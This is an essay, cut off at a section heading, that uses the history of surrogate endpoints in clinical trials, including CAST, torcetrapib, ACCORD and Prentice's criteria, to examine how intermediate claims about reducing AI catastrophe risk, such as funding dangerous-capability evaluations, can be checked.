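# Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials as a model for intermediate claims in AI strategy

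## Surrogate endpoints and intermediate claims about AI risk

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in medical trials in place of the outcome that patients care about. Blood pressure is the standard example. People take blood-pressure drugs to avoid strokes and heart attacks, but a company with a new one generally has to show only that it lowers blood pressure. Using surrogates saves years and a great deal of money. It has also gone badly wrong, most famously with a group of heart-rhythm drugs. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming) recounts that these drugs reduced irregular heartbeats but tripled the death rate.

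AI strategy means deciding what to fund, build or regulate so that advanced AI does less harm. Many of its practitioners worry most about catastrophes such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Nobody can measure whether a particular grant or law made such an event less likely, so the case for either depends on intermediate outcomes that people can measure, such as whether AI companies adopted a safety test. Medicine has several decades of experience judging when an intermediate outcome is an adequate substitute for the final one.

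### Trials, treatment effects and endpoints

A treatment effect is the difference an intervention makes to a measurement, compared with what would have happened without it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted much the same wording in *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), which makes the comparison with what would have happened "to the same subjects under alternative treatment". Nobody can observe this difference directly, because over a given period a patient either takes the drug or does not.

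In a randomised trial, researchers get round the problem by assigning each participant by chance to the treatment or to an alternative, often a placebo (a dummy pill), and then comparing the two groups over time. Wolfson and Henn (2014) explain in *Hard, harder, hardest* that random assignment on average balances every other characteristic between the groups, including those that nobody measured or thought of. If one group then does better, researchers can attribute the difference to the treatment.

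Researchers running a clinical trial compare groups on an endpoint, a variable that they define precisely in advance. The glossary in the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), from the joint Biomarker Working Group of the FDA and the US National Institutes of Health, reserves the term "clinical outcome" for how a person "feels, functions or survives". An endpoint that records such an outcome is the true endpoint, the one that matters in itself. Prentice (1989) used the word "true" in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, which proposed a strict statistical test for surrogates.

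A marker is any earlier or easier measurement proposed as a stand-in for the true endpoint. It becomes a surrogate endpoint when researchers use it to judge the treatment. Blood pressure is the best-known marker. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, wrote that lowering high blood pressure gives the patient no immediate benefit and does not improve physical functioning. Doctors care about it because trials have shown that lowering it prevents heart attacks and strokes. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, give several examples of surrogate endpoints. One trial measured daytime blood pressure two months after patients joined, although the outcomes of real interest were stroke, heart disease and death. Another measured tumour shrinkage in place of survival.

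### Why trials use surrogates

The most obvious reason to use a surrogate endpoint is to save time. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) looked at trials in early HER2-positive breast cancer, which many patients survive for a long time. It took about 13 years for a fifth of the patients to die, but about 6 years for a fifth of them either to die or to have the cancer return. A trial that counts recurrences as well as deaths can therefore report in roughly half the time.

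Longer trials cost more. *Phase three* trials, the large ones that usually come last before licensing, have median cost estimates of up to $21.4 million, according to *Scoping and targeted reviews to support development of SPIRIT and CONSORT extensions*.

Rare outcomes make both problems worse, and a little arithmetic shows how much. Suppose that 1% of untreated patients die within the period of a trial, and that a drug cuts this to 0.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs in each group roughly

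n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

patients, where p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates. That comes to about 35,000 people per group. Almost all of them will survive whichever pill they take, and so contribute next to nothing to the answer. Everybody has a blood pressure, on the other hand. If the drug lowers it by 5 points on average, and patients ordinarily vary with a standard deviation of 15, the equivalent calculation gives about 140 people per group.

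Waiting for the clinical outcome can also be unethical, according to FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*. Relying on a surrogate instead is common. The FDA approved 45% of new drugs between 2010 and 2012 on the basis of a surrogate, according to the same page. Manyara and colleagues report that estimates of the share of trials with a surrogate as their main outcome range from 20% to 78%, depending on the disease and on how one defines a surrogate.

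### Prognostic markers and surrogates

A measurement that predicts an outcome is not necessarily a good surrogate for it. For example, the oil-pressure light on a car's dashboard can predict engine damage, but disconnecting the light does not protect the engine.

A car's oil pressure light is an excellent prognostic marker, meaning that it predicts the outcome, whether or not changing the marker changes the outcome. Engines seize more often when the light is on, and a driver who knows nothing else about engines is right to pull over. Suppose a garage starts to judge its repairs by whether the light goes out. One car is low on oil, so the mechanic tops it up, the light goes out and the engine is safe. Another car has worn bearings, and the mechanic pours in a thicker oil. The pressure rises and the light goes out, but the bearings are still worn. A third mechanic cuts the wire to the bulb,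 and the garage rates this repair the best of all because the light can't come on again.

The light was a good guide to which cars were in trouble, but to only one of the repairs. To use a marker as a surrogate, researchers need to know that a treatment's effect on the marker predicts its effect on the true endpoint. They can't learn this from information about which patients do well, however much they have. Buyse and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of marker by their use. A doctor can use a prognostic marker to manage an individual patient, but a developer who wants to replace the final endpoint in a trial also needs evidence about treatment effects.

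Even people who know the field well sometimes mistake a correlate of the true endpoint for a valid surrogate. Cancer patients whose tumours shrink live longer than those whose tumours do not, and DeMets and colleagues observe that tumour shrinkage is often treated as a valid surrogate "simply because" of this. But patients whose tumours shrink may have had milder disease from the start. The drug may also affect survival in ways other than shrinking the tumour. An effect on the true endpoint that does not pass through the marker is called an off-pathway effect.

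Off-pathway effects differ from drug to drug, so evidence that a surrogate works for some drugs may not hold for others. FDA's *Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* warns that some therapies have improved a marker that regulators accepted in one setting but proved useless or harmful in another, usually because of effects that the marker does not register. A marker's intervention class is the set of similar interventions for which researchers have checked it. Blood pressure has a broad intervention class, since many trials of different drugs have found that lowering blood pressure reduces strokes. Even so, DeMets and colleagues caution that a surrogate may fail for a new class of drug, or for another drug in the same class.

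### Why AI strategy gets no feedback from outcomes

A cardiologist who doubts that a marker predicts deaths can, with enough time and money, run a trial that counts deaths. Someone trying to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe can't do the same, because none has happened. If one does happen, it may be the only one, because people could not try again after extinction or a permanent loss of control. Somewhat smaller disasters might happen a few times and would be informative, but a few events spread over changing technology are a poor basis for estimating a rate.

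*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that extinction cannot serve as a controlled experimental endpoint. It adds that if humanity lost control of its affairs and had not recovered by the time observation ended, this would not establish that the loss was permanent.

A decade without a catastrophe can be very weak evidence that a safety programme works. For example, suppose that the chance of catastrophe over ten years is 10%, and that a safety programme, if it works, reduces this to 9% (both numbers are invented). An observer starts out thinking it equally likely that the programme works and that it does nothing. Ten years without a catastrophe have a probability of 0.91 if the programme works and 0.90 if it doesn't, so by Bayes' rule her confidence should rise from 50% to 0.91 ÷ (0.91 + 0.90), or 50.3%. If a catastrophe happened and she survived it, her confidence should fall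 to about 47%. Yet a programme that reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be an extraordinary success.

The underlying reason for this is that there is no untreated comparison. With the same 10% and 9%, the sample-size formula gives about 13,500 worlds in each group, and there is only one world. Treating some companies or countries and not others doesn't help, at least when the outcome is the catastrophe itself. Wolfson and Henn list among the basic assumptions of a trial that one participant's outcome does not depend on the treatment another participant receives. A catastrophe that began at a careless company would also affect the careful ones.

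A favourable outcome after an intervention does not by itself show that the intervention prevented harm, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes. The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is similarly inconclusive, and people already disagree about how to interpret it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes an argument that, because nobody has demonstrated a catastrophe, mitigation research has time to mature, or there is no urgency at all. The paper responds that nobody can simply assume mitigation will keep pace with AI capabilities.

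The remaining option is to study the steps that lead to a catastrophe or to its prevention, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends.

### An example: funding dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do something seriously harmful, such as break into a well-defended computer network or help an amateur make a biological weapon. Consider a philanthropist who pays for such tests because she believes that *funding dangerous-capability evaluations lowers the chance of catastrophe*. Stated like that, the belief is out of reach of any observation. But it depends on several nearer claims, which form a chain:

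1. Labs (the companies that build the most capable models) run the evaluations.
2. The results delay the release of a model.
3. The lab uses the delay to fix the fault that the evaluation found.
4. The fix lowers the chance of catastrophe.

Each of these is an intermediate claim, a nearer claim that a conclusion about catastrophe risk depends on. Some are easier to check than others.

The first is easy to check, since anyone can predict today that a named lab will publish the results of a named evaluation before its next major release, and then see whether it does. The philanthropist also wants to know whether her money caused this, because the lab might have run the evaluation without it. She needs a comparison to find out, just as a trial needs one to measure a treatment's effect on a marker.

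An outsider can also date a delay if the lab had announced a release or admits to having planned one. The cause is harder to establish, since the lab may have waited for commercial reasons and may prefer to give a different explanation. Advance commitments help because a written threshold shows outsiders beforehand which results ought to hold a model back. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that many developers have published safety frameworks with thresholds that are supposed to trigger specific safety measures, but considers it too early to know whether the companies will keep these commitments.

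The third claim can be partly checked. Testers can repeat the evaluation on the repaired model by a set date and see whether it passes. It may take much longer to find out whether the fault is gone or just no longer shows up on that test.

No date works for the fourth, because the world will probably reach any chosen year without a catastrophe, with or without the fix.

The table sets the example beside a trial of a blood-pressure drug.

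| Medical term | Blood-pressure drug | Dangerous-capability evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | The new drug | Funding for the evaluations |
| Trial | Patients assigned by chance to the drug or a placebo | **No counterpart** for catastrophe: one world, no untreated group |
| Marker | Blood pressure after two months | Evaluations run, releases delayed, faults fixed |
| True endpoint | Stroke, heart disease, death | Catastrophe, of which there are no observations |
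| Intervention class | Drugs for which earlier trials measured both blood pressure and strokes | **No counterpart**: no intervention for which anyone has checked these markers against catastrophe |

The empty cell for the trial concerns only the bottom of the chain. Higher up, the philanthropist could run a sound experiment. She could award her grants by lottery among the groups that apply to build evaluations, then count how many of the resulting tests the labs use. She would then know the effect of her money on a marker, which is often all that the maker of a new blood-pressure drug learns from its own trial. Unlike her, the drug company can rely on other researchers' trials that counted strokes to link blood pressure to strokes.

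## Drugs that improved the marker and raised deaths, 1982–2009

The makers of heart-rhythm drugs in the 1980s had no equivalent evidence. Doctors knew that heart attack survivors often have extra heartbeats, in which the main pumping chambers contract too early, and that patients with many of them are more likely to die. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports an almost fourfold increase in the risk of cardiac death. Many of these deaths are sudden. The chambers quiver instead of pumping, and the patient dies within minutes unless someone restarts the heart with an electric shock. Cardiologists reasoned that a badly timed extra beat could set this off, so a drug that suppressed the extra beats should save lives.

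### Why doctors trusted the marker

The reasoning was better than it looks in hindsight. The drugs did suppress the extra beats, and there was evidence that the beats were dangerous in themselves. CDEK's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Pilot Study (CAPS)*, an entry in a database of drug trials, says epidemiological studies had indicated that the beats added to the risk of sudden death independently of damage to the heart. They therefore seemed to be more than a sign of a badly damaged heart.

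The evidence on deaths was much weaker. By the early 1980s, researchers had published several long trials of at least 100 patients each, and none had found a statistically significant effect on mortality, according to the CDEK entry. The trials may have been too small or used the wrong drugs, or the treatment may not have saved lives. Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* reports that a 1983 systematic review found no evidence that the treatment saved lives. It adds that some trials suggesting the drugs were lethal went unpublished for commercial reasons.

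The FDA nevertheless approved two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, for patients whose irregular heartbeats were life-threatening or caused severe symptoms. Doctors soon prescribed them far more widely. The cardiologist James Maloney complained in an editorial, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989), that advertisements in medical journals had played down the drugs' known risk of worsening heart rhythms.

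Philosophers of medicine still disagree about who or what was to blame. Leefmann's *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* (2021) compares two accounts. Howick blames doctors' reliance on a biological mechanism they only partly understood, while Holman blames the drug companies. Holman says that the FDA and the companies held a conference to decide whether trials had to count deaths or could count extra beats, and that the cardiologist who led it had company funding and headed off critical discussion. He also points out that Bernard Lown, a leading proponent of the theory, thought only a minority of patients needed their extra beats suppressed. The two accounts are compatible, because the companies had a strong motive to promote the marker and it was plausible enough for honest cardiologists to believe in it.

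### The pilot study and the design of CAST

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began planning a pilot study in October 1982. The researchers randomly assigned 502 heart-attack survivors to one of four drugs or a placebo and followed each patient for a year. They confirmed that encainide, flecainide and a third drug, moricizine, suppressed extra heartbeats, and they saw no major toxicity. With only about 100 patients per group, they could hardly have detected an effect on deaths. At the rates the later trial recorded over ten months, about 8 of 100 patients on encainide or flecainide would have died, compared with about 3 of 100 on placebo, and chance could easily produce a difference that size.

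The full study, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), began enrolling patients in June 1987. According to DeMets and Friedman's *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the investigators planned to enrol 4,400 heart attack survivors who had extra heartbeats with few or no symptoms. They expected 11% of the untreated patients to die suddenly over three years, and wanted a 90% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in these deaths.

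Before the main comparison, every patient took one or more of the three drugs during a run-in period. Only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% could continue. The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to either the drug that had reduced their extra beats or a matching placebo. By the end of March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 patients and randomised 1,727 (75%), according to the CAST investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989).

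The run-in makes CAST an unusually clean test of the marker, because a drug had already suppressed extra beats in everyone in the comparison, including the patients later given placebo. If suppressing extra beats saved lives, it should have done so in these patients. In many other failed trials, one can argue that the drug moved the marker too little or in only some patients.

The investigators were confident enough to plan a one-sided test, which checks only whether patients on the drug do better than patients on placebo. If the drug killed people, the result would count as a failure to show benefit, just as it would if the drug had no effect. DeMets and Friedman give two reasons for this choice: the trial was not meant to demonstrate harm, and the monitoring board, the independent group that reviews data during a trial, was unlikely to let patients keep dying until the evidence was strong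 enough to demonstrate it.

In March 1987, before the first patient enrolled, the board tightened the one-sided significance level for showing benefit from 5% to 2.5%, the same standard a drug must meet in an ordinary two-sided 5% test. It also added a matching advisory boundary for harm, which the members did not expect to need.

### The early stop in 1989

The board first looked at deaths in September 1988. It had chosen to see the groups labeled only "Drug X" and "Drug Y", without knowing which was the placebo. There had been 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients in one group and 19 among 571 in the other. The difference was striking, but 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number expected in the trial, and the board wanted to learn about long-term use. It left the labels in place and agreed to meet again in six months.

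DeMets and Friedman calculate that 3 deaths against 19 would have crossed the boundary for harm. But clinics had not yet reported all their deaths, and the complete count at that date was 10 against 22, which would not have crossed it. If the board had stopped the trial in September, its evidence would have weakened over the following weeks as the missing reports arrived.

The gap then widened. Staff at the coordinating centre, who reviewed the figures monthly, alerted the Institute in late January 1989, and the board learned on 2 March which group was taking the drugs. In April the board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. By then 56 of the 730 patients on the two drugs had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The trial had recorded only 15% of the sudden deaths it had planned for.

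In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide and 26 of 743 on placebo had died or had a cardiac arrest, over a mean follow-up of ten months. These figures are usually reported as deaths, but DeMets and Friedman's table labels them "deaths and cardiac arrests" and shows that doctors resuscitated 7 of the patients on the drugs and 1 on placebo. The drugs multiplied the risk by 2.4 if the resuscitated patients are included and by 2.2 if they are not. The common statement that the drugs tripled the death rate is therefore a little too strong for deaths from all causes. It is closer for deaths and arrests due to irregular rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent and which occurred in 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

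Pratt and Moye (1990) point out in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that companies already had data on more than 3,000 patients who had taken the two drugs, and that those data gave no sign of this danger. CAST detected it with a quarter as many patients on the drugs, probably because it had a placebo group. Doctors normally blame heart disease when a patient who has it dies suddenly, so only a comparison can show that more of these patients are dying than would have died without the drugs.

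Pratt and Moye also noticed that the placebo group's rate of death from irregular rhythm was as low as that of heart-attack survivors in earlier trials who had no extra beats. The run-in may explain this, because patients whose extra beats are easily suppressed by a drug may have healthier hearts. If so, a doctor who compared patients whose beats the drugs suppressed with patients whose beats persisted would have seen the first group live longer and credited the drug.

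### Moricizine and CAST II

The board let testing of moricizine continue. The drug differed pharmacologically from the other two, few patients had taken it, and the early results slightly favoured it. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the investigators renamed the trial CAST II and tried to recruit patients at higher risk, with weaker hearts and more recent heart attacks.

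During the run-in to the original CAST, every patient took an active drug, so the investigators could not tell whether the drugs were killing people in the first days of treatment. DeMets and Friedman report that deaths in this period had seemed higher than expected. In CAST II the investigators therefore gave half of the patients a placebo for the first two weeks.

By July 1991, 15 patients had died suddenly during the first two weeks on moricizine, compared with 3 on placebo. The final count was 17 to 3. In the long-term part of the trial, the drug appeared to make little difference. The board put the chance of eventually showing a benefit at less than 10% and stopped the trial. The original design had no placebo group for the first two weeks, so it would not have revealed the difference in early deaths.

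### Explanations for the deaths

Nobody has established exactly how the drugs killed. The James Lind Library, a history of fair tests in medicine, gives the usual explanation, that the drugs can themselves cause dangerous heart rhythms. Doctors knew about this risk before CAST, but they thought it arose soon after a patient started treatment. Pratt and Moye report that the excess deaths on encainide and flecainide were spread over the whole trial.

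This timing would make sense if the drugs were dangerous mainly when something else went wrong. Maloney suggested in 1989 that they might make the heart more likely to quiver when part of it is short of blood. A patient could then take flecainide safely for months and die during a new heart attack that he would otherwise have survived. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, a recent review, also attributes the deaths to poor blood supply and scarred heart muscle. It notes that only 19% of CAST's patients had undergone angioplasty to open a blocked artery, and another 19% had undergone bypass surgery.

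CAST does not prove that extra beats are harmless. Suppressing them may have saved a few patients while another effect of the drugs killed more, and a trial that counts only total deaths cannot separate the two effects. Maloney mentions that beta blockers, another type of heart drug, improve survival in similar patients, apparently for reasons unrelated to extra beats, so the marker was a poor guide to their benefit too.

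### How many people the drugs killed outside the trial

*Testing Treatments* repeats an estimate that heart-rhythm drugs, when their use peaked in the late 1980s, caused tens of thousands of deaths a year in the United States, more than the number of Americans killed in action in the whole Vietnam War. Other writers often quote this comparison, but it is much less certain than the trial's result.

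The drugs caused between 4 and 5 extra deaths per 100 CAST patients over ten months. According to Maloney, manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide when the trial stopped. If all of them had been like the patients in CAST, the two drugs would have killed 8,000 to 10,000 people in ten months. About 41,000 Americans were killed in action in Vietnam. For the two drugs to kill that many people in a year, at least 700,000 such patients would have had to take them. The larger estimate must therefore include deaths from older rhythm drugs that CAST did not test.

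There is some evidence against the older drugs too. Fleming and DeMets cite a pooled analysis of six trials of quinidine, which doctors gave to stop atrial fibrillation, a different rhythm disorder, from returning. After a year, quinidine had kept 50% of patients in a normal rhythm, compared with 25% of those who did not take it, but it raised the death rate from 0.8% to 2.9%. Lidocaine cut one dangerous rhythm by a third but increased deaths by a third. These drugs and patients differed from those in CAST, though, and multiplying CAST's death rate by the number of people who took any rhythm drug is little better than a guess.

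Even for encainide and flecainide, many users had not had a recent heart attack. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* describes a study in which 236 flecainide patients whose rhythm problems began in the upper part of the heart were compared with 154 patients at a research clinic. Six-year survival was about the same in both groups. The study was small and not randomized, so it can't rule out a moderate harm. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, accepts the warning against giving flecainide to people with a past heart attack and a weakened heart, but argues that doctors have wrongly extended the warning to many other heart conditions.

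If only a quarter of the 200,000 users resembled CAST's patients, the two drugs still killed at least 2,000 people in ten months. It is reasonable to conclude from the trial that the drugs caused thousands of deaths. The estimate of tens of thousands a year may be true, but it depends on assumptions that nobody has been able to check.

### Milrinone and other heart-failure drugs

In heart failure the heart pumps too little blood, which leaves patients breathless and quickly exhausted. Milrinone makes the heart contract more forcefully. In early studies it increased the amount of blood pumped and let patients exercise longer. The FDA worried about the long-term effects of such drugs because related ones had already proved harmful, and researchers ran a trial that counted deaths.

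A trial of milrinone enrolled 1,088 patients with severe heart failure, according to DeMets's lecture slides, *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*. All the patients received standard treatment, and the trial randomly assigned them to take either milrinone or a placebo as well. Fleming and DeMets report that 29% of the milrinone group died, compared with 23% of the placebo group (P = 0.04). This is weaker statistical evidence than CAST's, but flosequinan, a drug that eases the heart's work by widening blood vessels, also raised deaths. The FDA approved it because it improved exercise tolerance, on condition that the company complete a survival trial. It raised the death rate by 43%, and the manufacturer withdrew it.

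Exercise tolerance is an unusual marker because patients care about it for its own sake. Someone with severe heart failure could reasonably accept a somewhat higher risk of death to be able to climb the stairs. But, as Fleming and DeMets argue, patients can't make that choice unless someone has measured the risk.

A trial that measures the true endpoint can also mislead, as the first vesnarinone trial did. In that trial, a high dose improved exercise tolerance and symptoms, but researchers stopped it after 16 deaths, compared with 6 on placebo. A lower dose improved neither exercise tolerance nor symptoms, but only 13 of 239 patients died, compared with 33 of 238 on placebo. Anyone judging by the marker would have chosen the wrong dose. When researchers tested the low dose again in a trial with 3,833 patients, about 23% of those taking it died, compared with 19% on placebo. Its apparent benefit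 in the first trial was probably luck.

### Torcetrapib and HDL cholesterol

HDL is known as "good" cholesterol. People with more of it have fewer heart attacks, and torcetrapib raised it more than any earlier drug. Barter and colleagues tested torcetrapib in 15,067 people (*Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, 2007). Everyone took atorvastatin, a statin that lowers LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, and half also took torcetrapib.

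After a year, torcetrapib had improved both markers, raising HDL by 72% and lowering LDL by a further 25%. But 93 people on torcetrapib had died, compared with 59 on atorvastatin alone, a 58% increase in risk. Heart attacks and other major cardiovascular events rose by 25%. Pfizer, the drug's developer, stopped the trial in December 2006.

Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by about 5 points and disturbed the body's salt balance, apparently by increasing the hormone aldosterone. Some researchers hoped that these side effects explained the deaths and that a drug without them would deliver the benefit of raising HDL. One such drug, dalcetrapib, raised HDL by about 30% without much effect on blood pressure. In a trial of nearly 16,000 patients, published in 2012, it did not reduce heart attacks or deaths. Torcetrapib's side effects may well have killed people, but raising HDL also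 seems to have done patients little good.

### Intensive glucose lowering in ACCORD

The ACCORD trial tested a target for blood glucose instead of a single drug. People with type 2 diabetes have too much glucose in their blood, and those with the highest levels have the most heart disease. The usual measure is HbA1c, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that has glucose attached, which reflects the average glucose level over two or three months. A healthy person's value is below 6%. In *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (2008), the ACCORD Study Group compared a target of below 6% with the more usual 7.0–7.9% in 10,251 patients at high risk of heart disease. Doctors could use any combination of drugs to reach the target.

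Intensive treatment lowered glucose. Within a year, the typical HbA1c was 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group. After an average of three and a half years, 257 patients in the intensive group had died and 203 in the standard group, an increase of 22%. The investigators ended the intensive treatment early, though the intensive group had fewer non-fatal heart attacks.

The ACCORD investigators could not identify the cause of the additional deaths. Patients in the intensive group took more drugs, gained more weight and more often had dangerously low blood sugar, but none of these clearly accounts for the deaths. The statistical evidence for an increase is also fairly weak, since the data are compatible with one as small as 1%. In the same year, the ADVANCE trial of 11,140 patients reported a glucose level in its intensive group similar to ACCORD's, with no increase in deaths.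 It lowered glucose more gradually and from a lower starting point. At most, ACCORD shows that its method of lowering glucose was harmful for the kind of patient it enrolled.

Glucose is a much better marker for damage to the eyes. DeMets describes a trial in which 1,441 people with diabetes received either tight or ordinary glucose control for an average of six years. Tight control clearly reduced loss of vision and the need for laser surgery. The researchers might have missed this benefit if they had relied on tiny bulges in the retina's blood vessels, an early sign of eye disease, because these got worse at first under tight control.

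### Markers that held up

Blood pressure has the best record as a surrogate endpoint. Fleming and DeMets cite two large trials in which treatment that began with diuretics, cheap drugs that make the body shed salt and water, reduced deaths or strokes. They were much warier of calcium channel blockers, a newer and far more expensive class of blood-pressure drugs. As of 1996, no completed trial had shown that these drugs prevented heart attacks or deaths when given for high blood pressure, and some studies suggested that they caused heart attacks.

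That suspicion was mostly wrong. ALLHAT, a trial published in 2002 with over 33,000 patients, compared a diuretic with two newer types of drug, a calcium channel blocker and an ACE inhibitor. Rates of heart attack and death were about the same in all three groups, although heart failure was more common on the calcium channel blocker. The investigators had dropped a fourth drug, doxazosin, in 2000 because patients taking it developed heart failure twice as often as those on the diuretic, although their blood pressure was only slightly higher. So blood pressure is a good guide to strokes and heart attacks across several drug classes, but a drug that lowers it about as much as its rivals may still be worse for patients.

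LDL cholesterol was a doubtful marker until statins arrived. Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 trials of diets and older cholesterol-lowering drugs. Cholesterol fell by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and overall mortality rose by 1%. Then a Scandinavian trial found that simvastatin, a statin, lowered cholesterol by 25% and total mortality by 30%. In 2005 the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration combined 14 statin trials with 90,056 participants and found that deaths fell by about 12% for each millimole per litre reduction in LDL. This relationship did not hold for torcetrapib, which lowered LDL by as much as some statins do but increased deaths.

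The CD4 count, the number of a type of immune cell that HIV destroys, was a bad marker in HIV research. In the Concorde trial, 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms took the drug zidovudine either immediately or only when they fell ill. Immediate treatment kept CD4 counts higher for three years but did not delay AIDS, and 95 people in the immediate group died, compared with 76 in the deferred group.

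Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, was the good marker. Fleming and DeMets were wary of it too, because the then-new protease inhibitors reduced it substantially but only briefly. Combining drugs made the reduction last. In *A Controlled Trial of Two Nucleoside Analogues plus Indinavir* (Hammer et al., 1997), adding a protease inhibitor to two older drugs cut the share of patients who developed AIDS or died from 11% to 6%. Regulators now approve new antiretroviral drugs, which act on HIV itself, if they keep the virus suppressed. This doesn't show that viral load is a reliable marker for treatments that work in other ways, such as drugs that stimulate the immune system without attacking the virus.

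### Four ways for a marker to fail

Fleming and DeMets describe four patterns of failure, each a different departure from an ideal case. In that case, the disease causes harm by a single route, the marker lies on that route, and the treatment affects the outcome only by changing the marker. The table matches the patterns with the cases that seem to fit best.

| What is wrong | Result | Cases that fit best |
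|---|---|---|
| The marker is not on the route from disease to outcome | Changing it does not help | HDL cholesterol, judging by dalcetrapib |
| The disease has several routes to the outcome, and the treatment blocks only the one that the marker is on | The benefit is smaller than the marker suggests | Possibly CD4 counts under zidovudine |
| The treatment works by a route that the marker does not register | A good treatment looks useless | Interferon gamma |
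| The treatment has some other effect, unrelated to the disease | The benefit shrinks or turns into harm | Encainide, flecainide, moricizine, milrinone, torcetrapib, older cholesterol drugs |

Interferon gamma is the one case here in which relying on the marker would probably have led researchers to abandon a good drug. Some children have an inherited disorder in which their immune cells swallow bacteria but can't kill them. Researchers expected interferon to restore the killing, and at first planned to continue the placebo group only long enough to measure this in the laboratory. Before the trial began, they decided to continue it long enough to count serious infections instead. Interferon cut infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on the killing of bacteria.

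According to Fleming and DeMets, a drug's unintended effects are usually the most plausible explanation when a surrogate endpoint fails, and the deadliest cases here support this. Such effects are also the hardest to guard against. Better knowledge of the disease can show that a marker is not on the causal pathway to the outcome, or that other pathways exist, but it does little to predict what a new drug will do elsewhere in the body.

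Sorting these failures by cause is partly guesswork, as Fleming and DeMets admit of their own sorting. Sodium fluoride, for example, is hard to classify. In a four-year trial of 202 older women with weak bones, it increased the bone density of the lower spine by 35%, but the women on fluoride had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 on placebo. The researchers concluded that fluoride made the new bone brittle. One could call that an unintended effect of the drug, or say that density was not quite the right thing to measure.

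ACCORD fits the four patterns even less well. Low blood sugar is dangerous, so some patients may have died because the treatment pushed the marker itself too low. None of the patterns describes a marker that is a good guide only within its normal range.

Fleming and DeMets point out that even in the ideal case, a drug's effect on a marker may be statistically significant but too small or too brief to change the outcome. Throughout, they had in mind Prentice's strict test for surrogates, which essentially requires the marker to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. A marker will nearly always fail this test if the drug has an important side effect.

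### Are the famous failures a fair sample?

This list of cases makes markers look less reliable than they are. Fleming and DeMets chose their examples to show that surrogates can mislead, and CAST became famous because its result was so shocking. When a drug improves a marker and then saves lives as expected, few people write about the marker. Researchers are also more likely to run a large trial that measures deaths when they already have doubts about a drug, as the FDA did about milrinone.

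Other omissions make markers look better. If a company sells a drug because it improves a marker, and nobody runs a trial that counts deaths, a failure stays hidden. If a public institute had not paid for CAST, doctors would probably have gone on giving encainide and flecainide to heart-attack survivors whose extra beats caused few or no symptoms. Unpublished trials also hide failures. Good drugs that failed on a marker are almost entirely missing, since companies rarely pay for a long trial of a drug that appears not to work. Interferon gamma is on the list only because its researchers changed their plan in time.

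The closest thing to a fair count in Fleming and DeMets is a review of 16 large AIDS trials of drugs of the same type as zidovudine. The treatment delayed AIDS or death in 8 of the trials, and the CD4 count improved significantly in 7 of those 8. But it also improved in 6 of the 8 trials in which the treatment did not help. A researcher who knew only that the CD4 count had improved should therefore have put the chance of a real benefit at 7 in 13, or 54%, compared with 50% without knowing the CD4 result.

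That accuracy is close to useless, and Fleming and DeMets compare it to tossing a coin. They want a marker to be wrong no more than 2.5% to 10% of the time, as researchers require of a definitive trial. But the 16 trials do not support the paper's broader claim that surrogates are "rarely, if ever" adequate in large final trials, because they cover one marker and one type of drug, and viral load, another marker for the same disease, did far better.

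Of the markers that Fleming and DeMets doubted in 1996, researchers later tested two thoroughly, blood pressure under calcium channel blockers and viral load under protease inhibitors, and both proved reasonably reliable. Someone in AI strategy therefore can't use CAST, milrinone and torcetrapib to estimate how often a plausible marker points the wrong way. These cases do show that a drug can improve a marker and still kill people, even when the marker has a sensible biological theory behind it, correlates strongly with survival and has the support of most experts.

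## Prentice's criteria and the share of effect explained, 1989–2004

The statistician Ross Prentice revised *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* for publication in October 1988, six months before the CAST board stopped encainide and flecainide in April 1989. He had already worked out the conditions a marker must meet to rule out a surprise like CAST's. Other statisticians were then willing to call a marker a surrogate if it correlated well enough with the true endpoint and made biological sense. Prentice wanted to keep the word for markers that can replace the true endpoint when researchers test whether a treatment works.

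### The definition

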